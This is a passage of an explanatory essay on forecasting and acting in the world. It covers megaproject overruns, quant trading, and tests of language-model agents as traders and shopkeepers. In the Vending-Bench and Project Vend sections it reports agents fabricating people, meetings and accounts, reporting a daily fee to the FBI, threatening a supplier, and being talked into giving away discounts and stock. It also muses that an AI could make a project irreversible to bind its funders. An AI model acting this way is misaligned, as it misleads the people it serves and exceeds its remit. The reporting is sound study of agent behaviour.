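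Cost overruns vary widely between types of project. Friedemann's *Why large projects fail. Especially Renewable Energy* quotes figures from Flyvbjerg's book showing that solar farms overran their budgets by 1 per cent on average, nuclear power plants by 120 per cent, the Olympic Games by 157 per cent and nuclear waste stores by 238 per cent. Flyvbjerg's team adjusted for inflation and measured overruns from the estimate used for the final decision to build. Averages can hide extreme cases. Only 18 per cent of computing projects overran by more than 50 per cent, but those overran by 447 per cent on average.

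Researchers at Boston University found a similar pattern in 662 energy projects, according to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025). More than 60 per cent of the projects exceeded their planned construction cost. Nuclear plants carried the highest risk and solar farms the lowest.

### Why estimates come out too low

Flyvbjerg blames some overruns on honest optimism. People usually estimate a job by listing its tasks and adding them up as if each will go smoothly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues once agreed that their textbook would take about two years. The only one with much textbook experience then admitted that he couldn't recall any taking less than seven years. They finished theirs eight years later.

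In the largest projects, where contracts and careers depend on approval, Flyvbjerg thinks deliberate understatement matters more. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) quotes a consultant who had asked an engineer why his cost estimates were always too low. The engineer answered, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

Slow building exposes a project to more surprises. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a financial crisis or another serious shock, a three-year project has a 14 per cent chance of meeting one and a fifteen-year project has a 54 per cent chance. Japan, for example, began building its Monju reactor in 1986. A fire shut it down in 1995, and a cover-up of the accident followed. The reactor was still not in full operation in 2011, when the Fukushima disaster turned public opinion against nuclear power. Maintenance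 flaws in about 14,000 components halted its restart in 2013, and the government gave up on it in 2016.

Overruns can arise even if nobody is optimistic or dishonest. Suppose a ministry compares five projects that would each cost 100 million dollars, and its honest estimates typically miss by 20 million either way. The lowest of the five estimates will be about 77 million on average. If the ministry picks the project with the lowest estimate, it should expect an overrun of about 30 per cent. An AI with no career to protect would make the same mistake whenever it chose the most promising of many uncertain plans, unless it lowered its expectations for the plan it chose.

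Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's account in 2018 and compared it to "fake news". They objected that a project's scope often changes between the decision to build and the signing of a construction contract, so a comparison with the earlier estimate counts the cost of an added station as an overrun. They also thought that explaining overruns as either errors or lies ignored how governments procure large works. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, add that the data behind the optimism explanation rest on "methodological artifacts".

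Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun* that good practice requires a consistent definition of overrun, and that their critics had broken every rule the paper lists. On scope, Flyvbjerg answers that planners know it tends to grow but keep underestimating by how much. His baseline is the right one for judging a decision to build, because the people deciding had no later estimate. It is less fair to the builders, who may have delivered exactly what their contract required.

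His claim about lying is weaker. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two co-authors wrote that error could not explain the underestimates and that lying explained them best. After discussions with Kahneman, he accepted that both optimism and deception matter. Either one produces a low estimate and a high bill, so we can't tell from the overruns alone which caused them. Interviews like the consultant's are better evidence of deception, but only for the projects they describe.

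### Slow planning and fast building

Flyvbjerg recommends planning slowly, while mistakes cost little, and then building fast. The designers of the Empire State Building knew how many beams and rivets it needed before work began, and they kept the floors so alike that crews improved with practice. It opened on schedule in 1931 and cost 41 million dollars instead of the expected 50 million, though the Depression had also lowered prices. Good planning in Flyvbjerg's sense includes a lot of testing, so his advice is closer to Brooks's than it sounds. The animation studio Pixar, for example, usually takes a film through eight rounds of script and audience feedback.

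Flyvbjerg also recommends building from repeated modules. The builder of a solar farm can correct a mistake in the first row of panels before installing the second, and the first row can produce power while the rest is unfinished. Builders can't run a half-finished nuclear plant to find its faults. He lists five types of project without extreme overruns: solar farms, wind farms, fossil-fuel plants, power lines and roads. All consist largely of repeated parts. Builders have also had plenty of practice with these types, so the comparison can't prove that modules made the difference. Air Quality News reports that the Boston researchers found that overruns at fossil-fuel plants grew over time.

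### Correcting an estimate from other people's projects

Flyvbjerg turned an idea from Kahneman and Amos Tversky into a method called reference class forecasting. The planner treats the project as one of a class of similar projects and adjusts the estimate for that class's past overruns, instead of trying to list everything that could go wrong. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013).

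Suppose a city's engineers estimate that a metro line will cost 2 billion dollars. The planner first collects completed rail projects whose promoters made estimates in the usual way, then sorts their overruns from smallest to largest. The city decides what risk $p$ of exceeding its budget it will accept, and the planner finds the overrun $u_p$ that only that share of past projects exceeded. If $E$ is the engineers' estimate, the budget is

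$$B = E\,(1+u_p)$$

*Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) gives a $u_p$ of 40 per cent for a 50 per cent risk of overrun and 68 per cent for a 10 per cent risk. The city therefore needs 2.8 billion dollars for an even chance of staying within budget, and 3.36 billion to reduce the risk of overrun to 10 per cent.

Hydroelectric projects show why the whole distribution of cost overruns matters. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019) gives a correction to their cost estimates of 34 per cent for an even chance of staying within budget, but 104 per cent for a one-in-five risk of exceeding it, because some projects overrun so badly. With the larger correction, an estimate of 2 billion dollars would call for a budget of about 4.1 billion.

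The method is a very crude model. It does not represent tunnels or contractors, yet it allows for surprises that no engineer could have listed, because past projects had such surprises. A project of a new kind, however, has no obvious reference class. If contractors learn that the city has set aside 3.36 billion dollars, they have less reason to finish for 2 billion. A more accurate budget also does not make a project cheaper. The Economist notes that Flyvbjerg's team helped assess the risks of HS2, a British high-speed railway whose costs have doubled.

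### Can ignorance help?

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that accurate estimates might stop good projects from starting. In 1967, after studying 11 development projects, he argued that planners typically underestimate the difficulties, commit to the project, and then turn out to be more inventive than they expected. He called this the hiding hand.

Flyvbjerg and Sunstein took Albert Hirschman to mean that benefits should usually exceed their estimates by more than costs do. That happened in 22 per cent of the 327 projects they studied. Denmark's Great Belt bridge, for example, cost 45 per cent more than planned, but its benefits were 90 per cent higher than estimated. On average, costs were 53 per cent above their estimates and benefits were 11 per cent below.

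The test compares percentages, which can mislead. Suppose planners expect a bridge to cost 100 million dollars and bring benefits worth 300 million. If costs rise by 50 per cent and benefits by 20 per cent, the bridge fails the test, although its net benefit has grown from 200 million to 210 million. Hirschman's claim probably still fails, because the average project brought no extra benefits.

Lavagnon Ika reached the opposite result. He asked World Bank supervisors to rate 161 projects from memory, and found the hiding hand four times as common as the combination of high costs and low benefits. In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg (2018) replied that people remember their own projects favourably, and that Ika had counted four points of a seven-point scale as success and three as failure. Both objections are strong. Even Ika accepts that a paper mill in Pakistan, one of Hirschman's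 favourite successes, became "a disastrous development failure".

### The bomb and the moon

By the standards of Flyvbjerg's database, the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, did badly. The plan President Roosevelt approved in December 1942 itemized about half a billion dollars, and the project cost about 2 billion. Its managers didn't know which way of producing the explosive would work, so they paid for several at once. If three methods each have an independent even chance of success, trying all three raises the chance that at least one works from 50 to 87.5 per cent, at roughly three times the price. Few managers can spend like that, but this project had top priority in wartime and Congress asked few questions.

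The managers could also change course. A small reactor ran in Chicago before the large ones at Hanford, in Washington State. The first Hanford reactor lost power soon after starting in 1944 because a by-product was absorbing its neutrons. Engineers revived it by using extra fuel channels that the builder, DuPont, had added as a precaution. In the summer of 1944, the Los Alamos laboratory gave up its first design for a plutonium bomb and reorganized to develop another, which it tested in July 1945.

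NASA budgeted for surprises on Apollo. Flyvbjerg says engineers first estimated $10 billion, assuming everything would work. After criticism they raised this to $13 billion, and NASA's leaders made it $20 billion before going to Congress. Flyvbjerg credits this margin for Apollo's reputation for staying on budget, although that reputation is a little generous given the usual total of about $25 billion, which includes years of inflation. As Schulman argued, part of a moon landing is worth little, so running out of money halfway would have wasted most of what NASA had spent. Managers also rearranged the flights when the lunar module fell behind schedule in 1968, sending Apollo 8 around the moon without it.

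Both projects show that an effort with a distant goal and a central staff can change its methods often. But people remember these projects because they succeeded, so they aren't evidence of how often such efforts succeed.

### Data centres in Texas and New Mexico

In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and other companies announced Stargate, a 500-billion-dollar programme to build data centres for AI. At its first site, in Abilene, Texas, two of eight buildings were running in March 2026 and the other six were due by the middle of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026) quotes Oracle as saying that month that work was progressing as planned, but a company's own assurance a few months before a deadline is weak evidence. In July Patrizio (2026) warned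 in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* that up to half of the capacity the industry had planned for the year could be late.

OpenAI and Oracle also dropped a planned 600-megawatt expansion at Abilene. Financing talks had failed, and power for the extra buildings was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips. The companies could cancel the expansion cheaply because the finished buildings worked without it.

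They had less freedom at another Stargate site, in New Mexico (TechRadar, *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*). *Oracle отложила строительство газопровода для крупнейшего дата-центра стоимостью $165 миллиардов* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the state's land commissioner twice blocked the route of the site's gas pipeline over water use and emissions, and that Oracle postponed the pipeline to 2027. In September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice over the energy delays, which cites events outside a company's control as a reason for not meeting a contract (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). A data centre can open one building at a time, but a pipeline must be complete before it can deliver any gas.

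### Plans that nobody can correct

All of these builders planned, so planning alone cannot explain why solar farms overrun by 1 per cent and nuclear plants by 120. The four conditions explain more of the difference. The ground under a tunnel changes slowly, but chips, prices and governments can change during a ten-year build. A solar farm's builder learns from the first row of panels, while a reactor's design fault may stay hidden until the end, when it is much more expensive to fix. Builders also have almost no other use for a half-finished tunnel.

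Unlike rock and concrete, other people respond to a planner's actions. Contractors bid low to win work, land commissioners refuse permits, and passengers stay away. The average rail project in Flyvbjerg's data attracted about a third fewer passengers than its planners had forecast. Some promoters deliberately make a project irreversible. Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, described the method as digging a hole so big that there is "no alternative to coming up with the money to fill it in". An AI that needed other people's money could do the same, and it would then be as committed to the project as its funders were.

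The record therefore counts mainly against plans that nobody can correct once building has begun. But it gives little reason to think that computing power alone improves forecasts. Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found that cost overruns neither rose nor fell among projects that opened between 1927 and 2011, although computers were invented and came into wide use during that period. However, if promoters wanted low estimates, they had no reason to use computers to produce honest ones.

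A project can run over budget and still succeed. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) puts the Channel Tunnel's cost overrun at 80 per cent. The tunnel's first shareholders lost most of their money, but trains have run through it since 1994. An agent that wanted the tunnel more than the profit could accept an error of that size, as long as it could keep raising money.

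## What do quantitative trading firms show?

A quantitative trading firm uses computers to find patterns in past prices and other data and to trade on them, often without anyone approving the individual trades. These firms are the strongest evidence that an agent can profit from a model in a world that responds to its actions, because the people they trade with are often trying to outguess them. They also have an advantage over tunnel builders because they can usually resell a small purchase they regret within seconds.

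### The Medallion fund

The most successful fund on record is Medallion, run by Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician and former code breaker Jim Simons. Gregory Zuckerman's 2019 book *The Man Who Solved the Market* made the fund's returns public. They averaged 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance* puts the compound annual return at 63.3 per cent before fees and 39.2 per cent after them, against 10 per cent for the stock market. Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success* reports one losing year after fees.

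These figures come from a journalist's book, not from published accounts. If they are right, luck can't plausibly explain them. A fund with a 50% chance of losing money each year would go 31 years without a loss about once in two billion tries.

The fund has stayed small despite its success. It is open only to employees and a few others, and according to The 7 Circles, it appears to pay out large sums each year to keep its size constant. Whether a fund can grow greatly affects how much power it could gain. Suppose a fund of 10 billion dollars earns 39 per cent a year after fees. If it could reinvest everything at that rate, it would have about 270 billion dollars after ten years and more than 7 trillion after twenty. If it has to stay at 10 billion, it pays out a total of 78 billion over the same twenty years.

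Renaissance's larger funds for outside investors have done less well than Medallion. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) reports that in 2016 Medallion gained 25 per cent after its higher fees, while the Institutional Equities fund gained 21.5 per cent and the Institutional Diversified Alpha fund 10.7 per cent. That was a weak year for Medallion, so the gap is usually wider. The outside funds probably earn less partly because their strategies must absorb more money, but Renaissance also has no reason to share its best ideas with outsiders.

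Much of the method is secret. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* describes thousands of short-term positions, some long, which gain if the price rises, and some short, which gain if it falls. The firm's public filings, which cover more than Medallion, show how quickly it changes its holdings. *Renaissance Technologies Depot* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the firm closed more than 1,100 positions and opened almost 570, and that its largest holding was 2.2 per cent of the total. It sold nearly all its shares in Nvidia weeks before they lost almost half their value, but it bought shares in Micron, which came under pressure soon afterwards.

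A model that is barely better than a coin toss can earn a steady income by making many small bets, provided the bets are independent. Suppose a trader wins or loses one dollar on each bet and wins 51 per cent of the time. The trader's chance of being ahead is 51 per cent after one bet, 58 per cent after 101 bets, and about 98 per cent after 10,000. The chance rises because the expected profit grows with the number of bets $n$, while the typical swing around it grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

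### Why a market differs from a room

Unlike a wall in a robot's room, a price already reflects other people's predictions. This helps ordinary buyers, as Hayek argued, but it makes profit harder for traders because public information has usually moved the price already.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that bought a company's shares for a day after a headline reported good results and sold them short after bad ones. On data from 2026, the rule seemed to earn 0.32 per cent a trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date. But 178 of the headlines had appeared after the market closed, so the test let the rule trade on them before they were published. When Wang made the rule wait until the market next opened, it lost 0.07 per cent a trade.

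Trading on a good prediction also uses it up, because a large order pushes the price against the buyer. Wang's simulation estimates this cost as the share's typical daily movement, $\sigma$, multiplied by the square root of the order's share of the day's trading. If the trader expects to gain a fraction $e$ on an order of $q$ dollars, in a share where $V$ dollars change hands each day, the profit is

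$$q\left(e-\sigma\sqrt{\frac{q}{V}}\right)$$

Suppose $e$ is 0.3 per cent, $\sigma$ is 2 per cent and $V$ is 100 million dollars. The most this prediction can earn is 1,000 dollars, from an order of 1 million. An order of 2.25 million earns nothing, and any larger order loses money. This helps to explain why a very profitable fund would choose to stay small. If $e$ doubles, the best order is four times as large and earns eight times as much. An AI that predicted prices much better than today's firms could therefore trade on a larger scale, though it would still reach a limit.

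Three terms describe how predictions and behaviour affect each other. Suppose an analyst publishes a finding that toolmakers' shares rise by 5 per cent in the week after they report good orders. Readers start buying within a minute of each report, so the whole rise happens in that minute. Computer scientists call this performative prediction because using the forecast changes the thing it forecasts. The Lucas critique is the economist Robert Lucas's argument that a pattern measured under one policy can vanish under another because people adjust to the change. The analyst's data came from a time when nobody traded on the pattern, so they could not show what would happen once people did. Reflexivity, a term the investor George Soros popularised, is a loop in which beliefs and facts affect each other. If the higher share price lets a toolmaker borrow cheaply and win more orders, the buyers'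 optimism seems justified, and they may buy still more.

A firm that finds a pattern therefore has to keep it secret and expect it to fade as others discover it. It also has to keep finding new patterns, which may be why Renaissance employs dozens of scientists.

### Three failures

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) bet that the prices of similar bonds would move closer together. For example, it could buy an old US government bond and sell short a newer one that cost slightly more, because the two would eventually pay out almost the same. Each gap was tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it had about 4.8 billion dollars of its own and assets worth about 125 billion, according to *Hedge Funds and the Collapse of Long-Term Capital Management*. A fall of less than 4 per cent in the value of those assets would have wiped out its capital.

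When Russia defaulted on its debt that August, frightened investors paid extra for the bonds that were safest and easiest to sell, and the gaps widened. By late September LTCM had lost most of its capital, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together 14 banks that put in about 3.6 billion dollars. Many of the gaps later narrowed and the banks recovered their money, so the fund's long-range forecast was largely right. The fund failed because its lenders could force it to sell before the forecast came true. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) treats excessive borrowing as the main policy problem.

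In August 2007 many quantitative funds lost money at the same time, although the stock market was fairly calm. In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated the kinds of portfolio these funds were likely to hold. From the timing of the simulated losses, they inferred that one or more large funds had sold quickly, first for 45 minutes on 1 August and then throughout the morning of 6 August. This lowered the prices of shares that other quantitative funds owned and raised the prices of those they had sold short. Those funds then sold too, and from 8 August the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew much of their money.

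One of the simulated strategies lost about 6.9 per cent over 7, 8 and 9 August and recovered 5.9 per cent on the 10th. A fund that had borrowed enough to quadruple these results would have lost about a quarter of its money in three days, and its lenders might have made it sell just before the recovery. Khandani and Lo also found that a simulated strategy that traded very frequently lost money that week but made money before and after it. This evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the funds' records. They call their explanation a conjecture, but it fits the timing well.

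An earlier version of Khandani and Lo's study quotes Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, who described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If price changes followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such move in the history of the universe. The funds' models had measured risk in periods when their rivals weren't all selling at once. Suppose each pair of the 51 per cent trader's 10,000 bets has a correlation of 0.01 because other traders hold the same positions. The typical swing grows from 100 dollars to about 1,000 while the expected profit stays at 200, so the chance of finishing ahead falls from 98 per cent to about 58.

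Knight Capital, a firm that carried out share orders for other brokers, failed for a simpler reason. On 1 August 2012 its software received 212 small orders and sent millions into the market over 45 minutes, leading to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, according to the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator. Knight had failed to install new code on one of its eight servers, where an old program started running again. That program no longer received a count of the shares it had already traded, so it kept sending orders. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made the problem worse.

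Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, or about 10 million a minute. The SEC found that an internal system had sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The old program traded in open loop, without checking the results of its orders, at a speed no person could match. Sensing the world often, as Brooks recommended, would have caught the fault, since a simple limit on Knight's total purchases would have stopped it.

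### Language models as traders

Trials of language models as traders have multiplied since late 2025. In the first contest of Alpha Arena, which the start-up Nof1 runs, six models each received 10,000 dollars to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four lost money, with ChatGPT losing the most at 63 per cent. Together, the six lost about 28 per cent. A week before the end, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but they finished with gains of only 22 and 5 per cent. In a later round, eight models traded American technology shares in four separate contests. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of their money overall, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*.

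A much larger trial had similar results. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which a language model traded its user's real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Only 16.2 per cent of the accounts ended in profit, though fees of 2.3 per cent a trade made profit difficult. In a later group, which traded mostly simulated money, the agents profited on 41 per cent of completed trades, compared with 50 per cent for ordinary people on the same exchange. The agents also borrowed about as much to trade volatile coins as less volatile ones. Barton and colleagues belong to the company that built both systems, so they had no obvious reason to make the results look worse.

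The accounts also tended to make the same trades at the same time. On one day, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same coin within an hour. The accounts are an extreme case because they all used the same model, but many investors now rely on a few similar models. In 凤凰网's *散户的外挂来了？* (2026), the finance researcher Irene Aldridge warns that this reliance could make markets more volatile.

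These contests cannot distinguish bad luck from lack of skill. Wang's study is better evidence, because it replayed three periods of the American stock market and gave six models 91 runs. From 2 January to 11 November 2026, the models' average returns ranged from a loss of 0.6 per cent to a gain of 8.1 per cent, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies gained 12.1 per cent. No run produced a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the market and common investment styles would have earned. The models' trades did no better than the same trades with each share replaced by a random one from the same sector. A mechanical rule that bought rising shares earned 19 per cent.

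Luck has a large effect on any single run. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The alpha of a typical one-year run has a standard error of about 7.2 points, so it would take about eight years of results to distinguish a true alpha of 5 per cent a year from zero with the usual confidence. Two-week contests are therefore almost useless for ranking models, and live tests such as *LiveTradeBench* (2025), which followed 21 models for 50 days, are only slightly better.

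Some results look better for the models. *When Agents Trade* (2025) found that agents often beat buying and holding, and one gained 40.8 per cent by trading Tesla shares. According to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), eight of the bank's agents beat a standard mix of 60 per cent shares and 40 per cent bonds. But according to *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025), tests on past data tend to make such systems look better than they are, because researchers often pick a few well-known shares that have already done well, try many strategies and report the best, or let the system use information from after the date of the trade.

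A language model tested on past trading may have already read about the period it is tested on. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how various shares had moved in 2022. It named the right direction 75 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Klement's *AI cannot pick stocks* summarises tests on Chinese shares in which researchers at Tsinghua University tried to prevent such recall by removing the companies' identities. Five of the ten models beat the Chinese index, and one gained 85.3 per cent against the index's 36.9 per cent. After the researchers subtracted the effect of investment styles, the best model had gained only 0.2 per cent by picking shares.

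The evidence has two gaps. Wang's largest models were mid-size commercial ones, so stronger models might do better, although Barton and colleagues found no clear difference between leading models on 416 trading decisions. Firms may also keep their successes secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote on his blog that when such strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while". Public trials therefore can't rule out that a firm with private data already trades profitably with a language model.

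The models were much better at following rules than at inventing them. In Wang's study, a single instruction to hold 30 per cent in cash when markets looked uncertain cut GPT-5.6 Luna's share of money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points, and the instruction worked in all six comparisons.

### From small bets to single large ones

Established trading firms still make money, but few come close to Medallion's record. NDTV Profit's *Bridgewater, D.E. Shaw Among Top Hedge Fund Gainers Of 2025* (2026) reports 2025 gains of 18.5 per cent at D.E. Shaw's main fund, 19.6 per cent at one of AQR's funds and 11 per cent at a Bridgewater fund that relies mostly on machine learning. The S&P 500 returned about 18 per cent that year, including dividends. Many of these funds try not to depend on the market, which makes matching its return more impressive. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October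 as hedge fund peers suffer losses* reports that Renaissance's two outside funds had gained 12.3 and 22.4 per cent for the year by the end of October 2026. newmoney's *Hedge funds* (2026) gives only 1.3 per cent for a model-driven fund at Marshall Wace, a London firm.

Crowding also persists. According to NPinvestor's *Citadel leverede tocifrede afkast i første halvår trods quant-uro i juni* (2026), Goldman Sachs told clients that in late June 2026 funds of this type had their worst five days since December 2023, mainly because traders were getting out of crowded positions.

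The successful firms arrange their work so that most of the four conditions favour them. Prices change quickly, but the firms' computers observe and act about as quickly. The result of a two-day bet is known in two days, and thousands of bets show fairly soon whether the model still works. A firm can reverse a small position at little cost. It can't stop other traders from responding, but it can hide its method, trade in small amounts and drop a pattern when it fades. LTCM borrowed so much that it could no longer wait, and in 2007 the funds couldn't all reverse their positions at once.

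A long, one-off move has few of these advantages. If the pump firm buys its larger rival, it does so only once, so it can't average its gains and losses over 10,000 trades. The result takes years to appear, the purchase is hard to reverse, and the rival's managers and customers will react. A model that is right 51 per cent of the time is almost useless here. The firm needs a much better forecast of this purchase, or a way to survive if the forecast is wrong.

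Situational Awareness, a fund that made large bets on AI companies, shows what can happen when traders stay with one view of the future. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, became known for a long 2024 essay on AI. The fund had grown to 45 billion dollars but lost 67 per cent in July 2026, according to News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. When chip shares fell, its lenders demanded cash, and it had to sell most of its public shares, some at a discount to the trading firm Citadel. Its borrowing reportedly reached 400 per cent. If that means it held four dollars of investments for every dollar of its own, a fall of about 17 per cent would be enough to cause such a loss. Aschenbrenner's view of AI may still prove right over ten years, but the fund could not hold its positions that long.

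Trading success is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI could forecast a takeover or an election. But profits from bets that last a few days can pay for projects that last decades. Simons and Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance, were among the largest donors in the 2016 American elections, supporting opposite parties.

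## What happens when language models run real businesses?

Unlike a trading agent, which places its orders on an exchange that always quotes a price, an agent running a shop has to find suppliers, keep stock, manage staff and deal with customers who argue. Andon Labs, a start-up that Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund founded in 2023, has tested language models at this work since early 2025, first in a simulation and then in real shops. The company now offers its own platform for such agents. It has also produced most of the public evidence, so outsiders have had few chances to check the results.

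### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent 500 dollars and a vending machine with 12 slots, and charged it 2 dollars a day. The agent looked up popular products and ordered them from wholesalers by email. When the products arrived, it told a second program, which stood in for a human helper, to stock the machine. The language model GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using facts about real companies. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score was the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

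GPT-4o also gave each product a usual price $r$, a usual number of daily sales $b$, and an elasticity $\varepsilon$, which measures how strongly customers react to the price. If they react in a straight line, the number sold at price $p$ is about

$$q = b\,m\left(1-\varepsilon\,\frac{p-r}{r}\right)$$

where $m$ adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety of goods. Suppose a drink costs the agent 1 dollar and usually sells for 2, with an elasticity of 1 and usual sales of 10 a day. At 2 dollars the agent earns 10 dollars a day. At 2.50 it sells 7.5 on average and earns 11.25, and at 3 it sells 5 and earns 10 again. The agent receives its sales figures every morning, so it could find a good price by trying a few. These customers also never remember a high price or complain to each other about it.

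Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, averaged $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried the task made $844 in five hours. But only three of Sonnet's five runs ended with more money than they started with, and in the worst it sold nothing. That run still scored $476, probably because the simulated clock stops when an agent stops acting. The lowest scores therefore understate how badly those runs failed.

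Most collapses began when the agent told its helper to stock the machine on the morning of an expected delivery. The goods were due later that day, so the helper reported an error. A person would have checked again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet treated the error as a system failure, announced that it had closed the business, and then reported the daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Another model threatened a supplier with legal action over goods that had already arrived. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave up, but recovered hundreds of messages later, when it noticed that an email about its delivery was dated after its attempt to stock the machine.

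Backlund and Petersson doubted that the agents had simply run out of memory. Each agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history, though it could also store notes. Across nine models, the day this window filled up had a correlation of only 0.17 with the day sales stopped, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger window. Nine models make a small sample, but Sonnet's behavior also suggests that memory wasn't the only problem, since it wrote a long summary of each day and never read any of them.

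### The fridge in Anthropic's office

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Andon Labs tried the same idea in Anthropic's San Francisco office. *Project Vend* describes about a month in which Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a shop with a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message its customers, who were Anthropic employees, on Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and, without Claudius being told, also acted as the wholesaler. Claudius was instructed to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

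Claudius lost money. It quickly found suppliers of unusual goods, and it refused requests for harmful ones. But when somebody offered 100 dollars for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost 15 dollars online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It charged 3 dollars for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge where the same drink was free. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, a small block of very heavy metal, others wanted cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without finding out what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid.

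Customers also talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free goods. One customer pointed out that a 25 per cent discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when almost every customer worked there. Claudius announced it would abolish the codes, but was offering them again within days.

Claudius also invented facts. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. On 31 March it described a conversation with somebody called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no Sarah worked, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next morning it promised to deliver goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which the security team explained that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. After that, Claudius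 went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what started the episode or why it ended.

### Records, procedures and a chief executive

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase, in which several things changed at once. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, powered Claudius, the AI agent running the shop. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius also got customer records, a web browser for comparing suppliers, reminders, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. It still had to check with a person before every purchase. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare.

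Anthropic thinks making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most useful changes. Before it answered a request for a new product, it had to look up the cost and the delivery time. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic.

Supervision by another agent helped much less. Anthropic installed a chief executive, Seymour Cash, running on the same model as Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and gifts by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. A third agent, which designed T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work.

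The better results therefore have several possible causes, including that employees had grown tired of asking for discounts. Some weaknesses remained after all the changes. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of January's onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its guard, well below California's minimum wage. An employee also convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a large group of colleagues had all voted for the same name for the new chief executive.

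Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal attack the set-ups from both phases. Futurism reports that the agent started with 1,000 dollars, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, the reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock. Ordinary customers don't try so hard to exploit an agent, but an agent competing for large sums would face people who do.

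### A lease, two employees and 120 eggs

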